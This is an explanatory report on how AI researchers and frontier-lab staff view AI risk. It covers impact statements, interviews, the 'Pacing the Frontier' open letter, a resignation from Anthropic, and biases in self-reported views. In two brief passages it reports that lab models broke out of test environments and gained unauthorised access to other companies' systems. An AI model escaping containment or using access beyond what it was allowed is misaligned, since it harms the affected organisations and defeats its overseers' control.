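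Jinnath and Zhao go too far in describing these authors as dismissing the risks, because someone can see a risk and not discuss it. The analysis also covers only 223 "no" answers to this question, about 12% of the 1,809 main-track papers, so most of the 53% probably chose "not applicable". Answering "not applicable" is closer to denying the risks, but the author may also have been in a hurry. Authors left the explanation blank for 17% of the "no" answers, and 15.5% of the main-track checklists contained at least one logical contradiction.

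The actual share of papers that discuss risks may be lower than the remaining 47%. Jinnath and Zhao found that some authors who answered "yes" cited a limitations section that covered only technical problems.

In 2020, by contrast, about 90% of NeurIPS papers included at least an attempt at a statement. The two conferences and their questions differ, but people plausibly write less about social effects when they can tick a box instead. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025) argues that the NeurIPS checklist encourages researchers to see ethics as bureaucracy.

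### Why some researchers see nothing to assess

Interviews help explain the blanks and denials. Between June and August 2023, Deng, Barocas and Wortman Vaughan interviewed 25 researchers with experience across 12 technology companies for *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers in Assessing, Articulating, and Addressing the Potential Negative Societal Impact* (2025). All published research, and most worked on AI, though a few worked in areas such as hardware security and virtual reality.

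Several researchers thought an assessment was unnecessary in their area, because they worked on theory, because they were already trying to do good (for example, by reducing the harms of other people's technology), or because of regulation. A computational biologist could think of only one possible harm, that someone might make a bioweapon, and expected the government to notice. A researcher at a financial technology company relied on its lawyers and security engineers.

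The biologist and the financial researcher had both considered only deliberate misuse. When Deng and colleagues took them through a structured assessment of their work, both identified ways people might misuse it by accident and agreed that these were worth writing down. They seem to have believed their earlier answers, but only because they hadn't looked very hard for risks.

Many participants also believed that research affects society only once it becomes part of a product. One, who worked on faster computer graphics, saw no need to consider social effects because other researchers, not customers, would use the results. People who held this view tended to leave product teams to assess the social effects. But researchers often didn't know which products would use their work, and one said that after handing it over "you basically lose control". The product team may also be rushing to meet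 a deadline, so it is possible that nobody assesses the effects.

The most widespread problem was that 23 of the 25 participants confused the ethics of doing research with the effects of the finished work. One participant, when asked about a time their team had assessed possible harm to society, described protecting the privacy of the people the team had studied. After the interviewers explained the difference, the participant realised that the team had been mixing up the two in its meetings.

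Suppose a team records volunteers to train a system that detects depression from a person's voice. The team gets everyone's consent, pays them fairly and stores the recordings securely. An employer could still use the system to screen out job applicants who sound depressed. Those applicants never consented, and an ethics board reviewing the study would normally consider only the volunteers. A researcher who confuses harm to the volunteers with harm from the system's use can honestly report having dealt with the ethics of the project.

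### How much the texts reveal about belief

Authors write for the reviewers who will accept or reject their papers, so what they write may reveal little about what they think. People also tend to give answers that make them look good (social desirability bias).

The timing supports this objection. Birhane and colleagues read 100 papers, the most recent from 2019, and only two mentioned possible harm. In 2020, 80% of NeurIPS impact statements contained some synonym of "negative". The measures are different, but researchers can't have changed their minds that much in a year, so they must have written about harm because NeurIPS required it.

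In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) traced 446 papers that were rejected by or withdrawn from ICLR, another leading AI conference, after a reviewer raised an ethical concern. They compared each paper with a later version. In 217 cases the authors had changed nothing related to the concern, in 153 they had mainly changed the wording, and in 76 (17%) they had changed their methods or procedures in a relevant way. In a closer reading of 25 cases, they found that authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after the rejection.

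This is good evidence that some concessions were insincere, but not that authors privately agreed with the criticism and ignored it. Usually only one of three to five reviewers had raised the concern, and the authors may have thought that reviewer was wrong. The study also can't include people who took the criticism so seriously that they abandoned the project.

The warning about genetic risk scores is more credible than a stock sentence about "malicious actors", which satisfies the rule at no risk to the author. The warning identifies a weakness that a reviewer could hold against the paper. NeurIPS (2026) now tells reviewers to reward authors for being open about negative effects, which makes honesty less risky but also gives authors more reason to make a show of concern.

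Company researchers may worry about harms that they leave out of their papers. One junior researcher whom Deng and colleagues interviewed was working on a face-swapping algorithm and had thought about how people under 18 might misuse it. The researcher kept quiet because the manager was excited about the project, saying, "I don't want to be a buzz killer." Another interviewee said that layoffs of AI ethics researchers had discouraged colleagues from raising such problems with their managers.

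But many authors probably have no careful judgement to hide. Sixteen of the 25 interviewees said they started thinking about the impact statement only when the paper was nearly due. A typical statement is best read as what a researcher could come up with in an hour or two at the end of a project. It shows which harms come easily to mind and which reasons for not worrying seem respectable enough to researchers to publish.

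Nanayakkara and colleagues did not list human extinction among the types of impact they found in the 2020 statements, although the median estimate of its probability was 5% in ESPAI surveys before and after that year. AI was much weaker in 2020, and few authors would volunteer such a fear about their own paper.

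## What staff at leading AI companies say in public

Surveys have reached few employees at frontier labs, who work with the most capable systems, often months before anyone else sees them. Most of what outsiders know about these employees' views comes from open letters, social media posts and resignation notices.

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies most modern AI, left Google in May 2023 so he could speak freely about the dangers. He told the New York Times that part of him regretted his life's work, and that he consoled himself with the thought that if he hadn't done it, somebody else would have. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" in June 2024. They asked AI companies to let staff raise concerns about risks without retaliation.

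### "Pacing the Frontier"

That statement, "Pacing the Frontier", came out on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and hacked into other companies, including Hugging Face. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, reprints the one-page text.

The signatories write that AI could help create a much better future, but that this isn't guaranteed. The leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research. Nobody can say exactly how much this would speed up progress, but the signatories see "a real risk" that AI will improve too fast for people to understand or control it. Industry, government and society may therefore need the option to gain time to address new risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight. Competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and the tools for slowing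 everyone down together don't exist yet. The signatories want the US government to support international work on the technology and rules needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

The signatories don't ask anyone to pause, or even to slow down now. Deseret News (2026) wrongly described the request as a call to slow development until humans can be sure of controlling the models. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, as saying "they don't want a pause". Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said that he and most of the signatories he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate of progress still much faster than today's.

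The list had 1,134 signatories on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reported 1,324 on 2 August, and ten days later Deseret News counted 1,376.

Many of the signatories are very senior. They include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei; four of his co-founders; the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI; and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Other signatories include Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining (the first and largest stage of building a language model) at Anthropic, and Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and left in 2024.

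OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement as companies, so their employees who signed it were publicly agreeing with their employers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that the nonprofits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI helped to organise the statement.

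### What a signature shows

People with very different expectations signed the same text. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the launch-day list, includes 70 signatories' explanations for signing. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic doesn't think the current pace is dangerous yet, but wants the option to slow down. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks a badly designed attempt at pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he would rather have a plan than a panic. Micah Carroll of OpenAI writes that the world may soon want a coordinated slowdown or "an indefinite ban on AI development". Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, an operations manager at Anthropic, writes that building things smarter than humans without knowing how to control them is "objectively, an insane and suicidal thing to do".

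Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta, thinks the most likely outcomes are good but that the risk of catastrophe is high enough to take seriously. Many ESPAI respondents expressed both views too. Drake Thomas of Anthropic is much more pessimistic. In a comment reproduced in thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, he puts the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction at roughly 40%, and gives another 30% to a future that falls far short of what was possible. He calls these numbers very approximate.

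Most of the comments are about the industry or the world. Swante Scholz of Google, one of the few who judge their own employer, writes, "I worry my company is contributing to AI race dynamics", which he thinks make catastrophe much more likely. It is usually impossible to tell whether the others think their company does more good than harm.

The AI researcher Andrew Trask compared the signatories with the number of people who list each company as their employer on LinkedIn. thezvi gives his figures for the evening of 28 July:

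| Company | Share who signed | Signatories | Staff on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |
| Total | 4.2% | 1,095 | 26,259 |

These shares are rough. The staff totals include recruiters and salespeople, some of whom signed, so the share among practitioners could be higher or lower. The Google figure is probably too high, because the staff total seems to cover only DeepMind, while the signatories include people from other parts of Google, such as a security officer at Google Cloud.

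About 96% of the staff in the table had not signed by that evening, and nobody knows what they think. Some must have disagreed, while others may not have heard about the statement in time or may have thought it too weak to sign. Of the launch-day signatories, 267 (24%) withheld their names from the public list, so others who agreed may have been too cautious to sign at all. The share of staff who agree could be anywhere from about 4% to nearly 100%.

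The differences between companies are also hard to interpret. Anthropic's staff were three times as likely to sign as OpenAI's. They may be more worried, but they may also have signed because Amodei did, or because the organisers had more contacts at Anthropic. A survey that invited a random sample of each company's staff, and kept their answers secret from their employer, could separate these explanations.

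### Criticisms of the statement

The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American labs paced themselves. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* lists this among the main objections. It is a good reason for American labs not to slow down alone, and the signatories asked for international tools because they accept this. It is harder to know whether China would agree to use them.

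O'Callahan (2026), a Google engineer who signed 'Pacing The Frontier', is more hopeful about an agreement with China than most critics. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, he argues that losing control of AI is as much against the Chinese government's interests as anyone else's, and that both sides would need ways to verify an agreement. He adds that leading Chinese companies publish their models, so outsiders would notice if they stopped. That would help, but a company could keep publishing last year's models while secretly training a much stronger one.

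Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, objected more bluntly: "It is their company. They could just stop." This objection doesn't apply to an ordinary engineer, who can't stop OpenAI by quitting, but it has more force against Amodei, who can tell Anthropic to stop training.

The usual reply is that the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by racing whatever the others do, even though all would be better off if they all slowed down. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher whom thezvi quotes, denies this. He thinks the danger is now so great that it is rational for a lab to stop even if the others don't, especially since doing so makes it easier for them to follow.

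Whether he is right depends on how bad a disaster would be for the lab itself. If winning the race is worth 10 to a lab, and it has an even chance of winning if it carries on, then carrying on gains it 5 on average. But if its taking part also adds two percentage points to the risk of disaster, it should stop if it would lose more than 250 in a disaster (since 0.02 × 250 = 5), which is 25 times what it gains by winning. A lab that thinks only of its share price might not put the figure that high, since it can't lose more than everything it has, but people who would die in the disaster might. thezvi wasn't persuaded that things had reached this point, but was less sure than two weeks earlier.

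Labs could also agree to slow down together without waiting for the federal government. In September, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on labs to agree on a pacing framework among themselves, in a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026). John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, had said when he signed that he would like labs to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily. Several signatories mention one obstacle, competition law, which restricts agreements between rivals to produce less.

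Other critics suspect that the large labs want rules that would keep smaller competitors out, or that they talk about danger to make their products sound powerful. O'Callahan replies that everyone he knows who signed is sincere. He is probably right about them, but rules that sincere people ask for can still protect incumbents. The suspicion is also more plausible for a chief executive who is preparing to sell shares to the public and wants to impress investors than for an engineer who signs anonymously and gets no publicity from it.

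Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about superintelligent AI for many years, criticised the statement as too mild. He said that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapse, the authorities would close it at once. Nobody would begin by saying that the bridge could dramatically improve commutes. He also thought the phrase "emerging risks" was vague enough to cover both a break-in at another company and the end of humanity.

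thezvi agreed with many of these points but defended the wording, because saying "stop" or describing extinction would have cost a lot of signatures. That is a sensible way to write a petition. It also means that the number of signatures tells us little about how many people at the labs fear extinction, since the authors deliberately left it out.

### Optimists at the labs

On the day Meta's chief scientist signed, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival labs' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that he presents "personal superintelligence", AI far more capable than people and available to everyone, as protection against a few companies and governments controlling the technology. In his July 2025 essay "Personal Superintelligence", he wrote that he was extremely optimistic that such AI would speed up human progress,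 but acknowledged that it would raise new safety concerns.

Other optimists at the labs say more about what a good outcome depends on. Ball, who signed the statement, thinks that "with even moderate prudence, things will probably go extraordinarily well". By prudence he means a serious effort by many organisations, and he wants governments to work out how they would slow AI down if they had to. His colleague Vie McCoy, who also signed, opposes stopping AI and sees "a thousand beautiful futures" ahead, but thinks coordination now could prevent some unlikely but terrible outcomes.

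Amodei has written at length about both the benefits and the risks of AI. In his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", he suggested that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years. He was describing what could happen if things go well, so the essay isn't evidence that he expects them to.

These are mainly judgements about AI, and judging one company also requires considering what its rivals would have done without it. If a rival would have found the same cancer drug eight months later, the lab that finds it first deserves credit for the lives saved in those eight months. That could still be an enormous number of people, but it is much smaller than the drug's total benefit. The same reasoning applies to any harm that the lab's rivals would have caused anyway.

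### Coxon's resignation and two replies

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old pretraining researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He had signed "Pacing the Frontier" six weeks earlier.

He wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", whereas he thought Anthropic's staff understand the risks but are locked in a race because they believe no rival would act as responsibly. *Anthropic researcher resigns* (Nolan, 2026) also quotes him urging other researchers to ask themselves whether to put their heads down because "it's happening anyway".

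In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he expected that pressure to race would lead it to cut corners. He also thought "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped to justify pushing ahead. So his post is better evidence of what Anthropic's staff believe than of any particular misconduct there.

*‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) notes that sceptics have long suspected AI companies of talking up the dangers as marketing. That theory fits Coxon poorly, because he left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received any of his shares. He still owns shares in OpenAI, but calling the company irresponsible is unlikely to raise their price. Fortune (2026) complained instead that posts like his leave the public anxious and unsure what to do.

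In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport found the replies from Coxon's colleagues more shocking than Coxon's resignation. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He personally estimated the chance of this at more than 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one.

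Hubinger's figure is more than twice the ESPAI median, which has no deadline. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that it is his own guess, and other serious researchers put the chance far lower. Reports have also made it sound more urgent than it was. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) gives it as over 10% "this decade", which suggests a deadline of about 2030, but Hubinger's decade runs to 2036.

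Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, replied with a longer thread in a personal capacity. He wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction or something similarly bad, possibly within a few years. He said they continue partly for commercial reasons and partly because they think they are racing less responsible developers. He added that many staff "desperately want to slow down" and that he works on safety research hoping to make the worst outcomes less likely.

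Marks also claimed that "In general, the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." Surveys of the labs could test this, but he gave no figures, and an employee of one lab can't easily know how worried people are at the others. Coxon gave the claim some support when he wrote that executives and senior researchers express fear in private but tone down their language in the press (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). The many senior signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" are also consistent with it, although petition organisers naturally try hardest to get famous people. In ESPAI, seniority made little difference, but most respondents had never worked at a frontier lab.

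If Marks is right, there are at least two possible explanations. Senior staff may know more about unreleased models and the state of safety research, in which case their concern is a bad sign for everyone. Or the early staff, many of whom are now senior, may have been worried before they arrived, because Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021 and presented the new company as the more careful one. Thousands of people have joined since, some for the salary. Comparing people who joined in the same year but now have different levels of access to unreleased work could distinguish these explanations.

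Amodei said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", according to paddo, and published a plan to keep building. So Anthropic's chief executive, two of its safety researchers and a man who had just resigned broadly agreed about the danger, but disagreed about whether someone who sees that danger should help build the technology.

Other people who left labs over safety have moved to new ones. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) names Hinton, Jan Leike and Sutskever as insiders who gave warnings before Coxon did. Leike and Sutskever resigned from OpenAI in 2024. By 2026 Leike was at Anthropic and Sutskever had his own lab, Safe Superintelligence. Coxon said he was leaving the industry.

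### The inside-influence argument for a company

Staff who stay at these companies mainly justify it by arguing that a careful person or company should help build a dangerous technology because less careful ones would build it anyway.

Suppose that the first lab to build superintelligence determines how things turn out. If a careful lab gets there first, the risk of catastrophe is 8%. If its rival does, the risk is 12%. Without the careful lab, the rival is certain to lead and the risk is 12%. If the careful lab competes and has a 50% chance of leading, the overall risk is

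0.5 × 8% + 0.5 × 12% = 10%

Its presence therefore cuts the risk by two percentage points, but one more strong competitor may also make everyone hurry. If this raises the overall risk by more than two points, the careful lab does net harm, even though it is safer than its rival.

All of these numbers are invented, and the result changes a lot with them:

| Assumption | Risk with the careful lab | Risk without it |
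|---|---|---|
| The example above | 10% | 12% |
| It has only a 10% chance of leading | 11.6% | 12% |
| It is less careful than it thinks, and its own risk is 11% | 11.5% | 12% |
| Competition adds three points to both labs' risk | 13% | 12% |
| Its safety research also cuts the rival's risk to 10% | 9% | 12% |

The last row matters because labs can do good without winning. A lab can publish safety methods that others copy, or show governments evidence of danger from its own models. A request for tools to slow AI down also carries more weight when the people building AI sign it. With enough influence of this kind, a careful lab might be worth having even if it always comes second.

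The fourth row is the main worry, and lab staff have described how it could happen. Hadfield wrote that he had seen the pace of AI pressure labs to cut corners on safety. OpenAI's Jason Wolfe wrote that competition rewards whoever moves fastest and accepts the most risk. Neither measured the effect, so we don't know whether it is half a point or five points.

It's also unclear how much safer the careful lab is. In the summer of 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The Next Web adds that Anthropic abandoned one of its unilateral safety commitments in February. These events give some reason to doubt that the two labs differ greatly in how well they would handle superintelligence, though labs with similar accidents could still differ in this.

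Staff are also biased judges of how careful their own lab is. If the staff of three labs each believe that their lab carries 8% risk and the other two carry 12%, at least two of the labs are wrong. Coxon's remark about paranoia is relevant because staff who exaggerate their rivals' recklessness will overestimate how much good their lab does by competing.

A more basic problem is the assumption that only the leader matters. Suppose instead that both labs eventually build superintelligence, and that either could cause a catastrophe independently of the other. The chance that at least one does is

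1 − (0.92 × 0.88) = 19%

The careful lab has then raised the risk from 12% to 19%, even if competition has no effect. So the argument works only if the winner can somehow protect the world from the labs that come after it, or if those labs learn enough from the winner to be much safer. Some people would find a company powerful enough to protect the world in this way frightening in itself.

Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that a 10% risk is better than a 12% risk when somebody will build superintelligence regardless, not that building it is good for the world. Someone at the careful lab could think that their company does good and also that the world would be better off if no company were building superintelligence. That person would have good reason to sign "Pacing the Frontier", since a coordinated slowdown would remove the race that justifies their company.

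### The same argument for one employee

When an employee resigns, the lab keeps competing and usually hires someone else, so the effect of resigning depends on how the replacement differs from the employee.

Suppose that a safety team of 50 people lowers the careful lab's risk from 9% to 8%. The average member accounts for 0.02 percentage points. If the lab could otherwise have hired somebody 80% as effective, the member adds only a fifth of that, or 0.004 points. The lab has an even chance of leading, so this comes to 0.002 points, or two chances in 100,000. With about eight billion people alive, that is still 160,000 lives on average if the catastrophe is extinction. (An equal share for everyone is generous to the less useful members of the team, and the replacement might also have been better.)

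The same calculation applies to people whose work makes AI more dangerous. If a brilliant pretraining researcher speeds up the race and adds 0.002 percentage points more risk than a replacement would, the expected loss is also 160,000 lives. Hinton consoles himself that somebody else would have done his work, but that is a good defence only for people who are no better at the job than their replacements would have been. Labs pay very high salaries to attract particular researchers, so they evidently don't think everyone is replaceable.

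The answer can therefore differ between a company and someone who works there. A safety researcher might do good at a lab that does net harm, because the lab would exist anyway and would be a little worse without them. A researcher at a beneficial lab might do harm by making its work faster but less careful. If a lab replaces a safety researcher with someone who was doing equally useful work at a university, part of the lab's gain is a loss elsewhere.

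Considering one job at a time also overlooks what employees could do together. A lab can replace one researcher in a few weeks, but Anthropic would struggle to replace the 546 people in Trask's count if they all left at once, so even a threat to leave could put pressure on the company. Coxon urged lab researchers to "call for different conditions", a request for collective action that doesn't depend on whether any one of them is hard to replace.

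Coxon trained models and Marks studies how to make them safe, so it could be right for Coxon to leave and Marks to stay even if they agreed on every probability.

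## How far self-reports can be trusted

Surveys, interviews, impact statements and open letters all depend on what practitioners choose to say. They could mislead us because the people who speak up are unrepresentative, or because people describe themselves and their work too favourably. Some of these biases push the answers towards optimism and others towards alarm.

### People who don't answer

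*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey on whether machines could be conscious, got answers from 6.2% of the AI researchers who received an invitation. The first ESPAI wave, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), had a response rate of 21%. Most other surveys of AI researchers had response rates between these two.

In the 2023 ESPAI survey, 68% of respondents were net optimists about advanced AI. The table shows what the share would be among everyone invited if nonrespondents had different views.

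| Net optimists among nonrespondents | Among everyone, at an 8% response rate | Among everyone, at a 17% response rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 33% | 36% |
| 40% | 42% | 45% |
| 50% | 51% | 53% |
| 60% | 61% | 61% |
| 80% | 79% | 78% |

Doubling the response rate does little to make the survey result more reliable, because most people still don't answer. At either rate, optimists are not a majority of everyone contacted if less than about 47% of nonrespondents are optimists, which is about 20 points lower than the share among respondents.

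We can judge how plausible that is by calculating how much more likely optimists would have to be to respond than everyone else. There were 68 optimists for every 32 other respondents, a ratio of about 2.1. If optimists were *k* times as likely to respond as everyone else, the true ratio is 2.1/*k*. With *k* = 1.5, the true share of optimists is 59%, and they stop being a majority only when *k* reaches 2.1, whatever the response rate.

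A factor of 2.1 would be surprisingly large. Grace and colleagues looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 nonrespondents to the 2023 survey. The biggest gap was for people in industry, who were 61% as likely to respond as the average researcher. People with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely. If net optimists had been about 1.6 times as likely to respond as everyone else, a difference as large as the industry gap, the true share of optimists would still be 57%.

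In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues found the same pattern in their 2019 survey. Respondents were more likely than nonrespondents to be academics, and their published work was less influential. Correcting for the missing industry researchers would probably make the ESPAI results slightly more optimistic, because the industry researchers who did respond gave somewhat higher chances of good outcomes.

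These comparisons can't detect people who stayed away because of their opinions, though there is some indirect evidence about them. According to AI Impacts, only about 15% of the people who looked at the 2023 questions left without answering any. That is roughly 490 people, or less than 3% of those invited. The other nonrespondents never saw the questions, so few can have objected to them. Margaret Mitchell told Scientific American that she ignored her invitation because she generally doesn't reply to strangers who email asking her to do more work.

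Katja Grace mentions a tiny informal poll which suggested that around 10% of nonrespondents declined because of their views, though she thinks this figure is too high. If it is right, and the other nonrespondents have the same views as the respondents, the true share of net optimists would be 62% if everyone who declined because of their views was a pessimist, and 71% if they were all optimists.

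Asking nonrespondents directly doesn't work very well. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) describes a survey that Müller and Bostrom ran more than a decade ago. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and longtime critic of AI, refused to take part because he considered the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". The organisers then emailed 28 randomly chosen nonrespondents and pressed them to answer, and three did. All three expected human-level AI sooner than the average respondent in their group did, so they evidently didn't share Dreyfus's reasons for not answering, but three people are too few to tell us much about the rest.

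In the UCL survey, 54% saw more benefits than risks, but that majority would disappear if those people had been only 1.2 times as likely to respond as everyone else. The organisers did not pay participants, and they report no comparison with nonrespondents. However, only 9% thought the risks were greater. For the two groups to be equally large among all those surveyed, people who saw more benefits would have to be six times as likely to respond as people who saw more risks, which is hard to believe.

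### People who never joined, or who left

Someone who thinks AI is harmful has less reason to become an AI researcher and more reason to quit. Suppose 1,000 computing students are evenly split on whether AI will do good. If 40% of the optimists and 20% of the pessimists go into AI, the field gains 200 optimists and 100 pessimists. If all 300 answered a survey honestly, 67% would say AI will do good.

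That figure would correctly describe what AI researchers believe. But it would be poor evidence that AI is good for the world, because much of the optimism would come from optimists choosing the job rather than from what researchers learned while doing it.

It isn't clear how strong this effect is. Jacob Coxon left the industry over his fears, and one developer Hagtvedt and colleagues interviewed said he might not be in the field if he let moral questions influence him. But if pessimists were steadily leaving, researchers with long careers should be more optimistic than new ones. Grace and colleagues found that most of the background traits they checked, including the year someone started a PhD, had minimal influence on views about the outcome of advanced AI. This is a weak test, since older researchers may have started out more pessimistic, and it doesn't cover people who were put off before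 they began.

Selection can also work the other way, since some people go into AI because they fear it. They are probably a small share of authors at large conferences, but they may be a large share of Anthropic's staff. If so, alarm among the staff is weaker evidence of what insiders have seen.

### Money and status

AI researchers' salaries, shares and reputations depend on AI's success. This can affect even sincere answers through motivated reasoning, in which people examine unwelcome arguments more critically than welcome ones. An engineer with shares in an AI company might dismiss a report on job losses because its sample was small, then accept a favorable study of AI tutors without noticing that its sample was just as small.

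O'Donovan and colleagues recommend being sceptical of anyone who assesses a technology in which they have a financial or political stake. They also cite an older finding from the sociology of technology, that people closest to a technology tend to be less certain about it than people one step removed. For example, a company's sales staff may be surer of its product than the engineers, who know what goes wrong.

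Industry researchers were only slightly more favourable than academics in the 2023 ESPAI survey, though we would expect a much larger gap if pay mattered a lot. Their median chance of an extremely good outcome was 12.75%, compared with 10% among academics, and both groups' median for an extremely bad outcome was 5%. Tech Brew reports that in the UCL survey, 25% of industry researchers thought AI companies should be free to train on any publicly available data, compared with 20% of the British public, while academics sided with the public.

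The gap was much wider when Michael and colleagues asked whether private firms had too much influence over NLP. Academics were 24 percentage points more likely than industry researchers to agree. Self-interest may affect answers about one's own employer or industry more than answers about humanity's long-run future.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of financial interest. Academics also gain from enthusiasm about AI, through grants and jobs for their students, so the gap between them and company researchers could understate that effect. The gap could also overstate it, because people who already like technology companies are more likely to work for one. A better test would be to ask the same people before and after they receive shares.

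Some researchers gain by stressing danger. Someone who runs an AI safety institute may lose funding if donors stop worrying, and has as much reason as the engineer to read the evidence selectively. In surveys of thousands of ordinary AI researchers, self-interest probably makes answers more optimistic overall. It could bias prominent people who warn about AI in either direction, and the only evidence is usually what each person stood to gain or lose, such as the shares Coxon gave up.

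### Rating oneself above average

People also like to think of themselves as good. The best evidence on researchers comes from Sweden, where *Bounded research ethicality* (Lindkvist, Koppel and Tinghög, 2024) surveyed 11,050 academics in late 2022, a third of those invited. The respondents came from all fields, and the results don't separate out AI.

Each respondent read eight rules of good research practice, such as telling the truth about one's research and declaring commercial interests. They then rated how well they followed good practice compared with other researchers in their field. About 44% rated themselves above their peers, 55% the same, and less than 1% below. Respondents also favoured their own field, though less strongly, with 29% rating it above other fields and 8% below.

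Lindkvist and colleagues conclude that researchers have inflated beliefs about their own ethics, since most of a group can't be better than its median member. The premise is true, but only 44% claimed to be better, which is less than half. Everyone could have answered accurately if 55% of researchers simply follow the rules, 44% do more than the rules require and 1% break them, because the median researcher would then be a rule-follower. It still seems much more likely that some of the 44% were flattering themselves, because hardly anyone admitted to being worse than their colleagues.

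The same ranking appears outside science. *Primus inter pares effect in high schools* describes a study in four countries in which people thought that they followed Covid-19 guidelines more strictly than their friends did, and that their friends did so more strictly than the average citizen.

If AI researchers are like the researchers in the Swedish survey, they will judge their own project more favorably than their field, and their field more favorably than other fields. This bias would therefore most affect answers about their own work, which surveys rarely ask about. But the Swedish survey was mainly about honesty and care in research, and an honest researcher can still build something harmful. Only one of the survey's eight rules mentioned harm to people, animals or the environment.

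Lindkvist and colleagues also describe a model by Chugh and Kern of how people respond when something threatens their view of themselves as ethical. In this model, people either behave better or find a justification, for example by making someone else responsible for the consequences. Many of the developers in the interview studies did pass responsibility to users, clients or lawmakers. The model doesn't show that they were wrong to do so, since a convenient justification can also be correct.

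Social desirability bias affects reports of conduct as well as opinions. *The Researchers' View of Scientific Rigor* compared animal researchers' accounts of their latest papers with what reviews of published papers usually find. Among the researchers, 44% said they had reported assigning animals to groups at random, while reviews found this in 27% of papers. For calculating the sample size in advance, the figures were 18% and 0.5%. Part of the gap may be because careful scientists are more likely to fill in a questionnaire about rigour. But a gap this large is a good reason to compare what AI researchers say about their precautions with what they did.

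It's harder to say which opinions about AI make someone look good. A researcher may want to seem proud of the field to a journalist and critical of it to colleagues. Michael and colleagues suggest treating the answers to their own survey as something between sincere belief and "signaling behavior", since respondents may have answered to show which camp they belonged to. Confidential surveys reduce this pressure, but signed open letters don't, and a signature may be partly a message to the signer's employer or friends.

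### An experiment on programmers

In *'It wasn't me'*, Román Almánzar, Grüning and Edinger-Schons (2024) tested whether a short text could change how much responsibility programmers feel. They recruited 263 people in the United States through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies, and randomly gave each person one of two passages.

The first passage claimed that leading experts agree that a programmer's main role is technical. It assigned responsibility for fairness to specialised teams, governments and managers, and for human rights to lawyers and social scientists. It added that fully autonomous systems will eventually be morally responsible for themselves. The second passage claimed that leading experts agree that the role is both technical and ethical, that programmers share responsibility for fairness, and that a machine can't be held responsible because people designed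 it.

Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with nine statements, such as "I will take corrective action to prevent further harm to marginalized groups." The researchers called the average rating "moral imagination". That term normally means the ability to picture how one's actions could affect other people, but the nine statements measured an intention to correct bias in AI.

| Average intention to correct bias (1 to 7) | Low-responsibility passage | High-responsibility passage |
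|---|---|---|
| All participants | 4.72 | 5.36 |
| More accepting of inequality between groups | 3.71 | 5.02 |
| Less accepting of inequality between groups | 5.61 | 5.70 |

The overall difference was 0.64 points, or 0.39 standard deviations, a small to moderate effect. Nearly all of it came from participants who were more accepting of inequality between social groups. The other participants intended to correct bias whichever passage they read.

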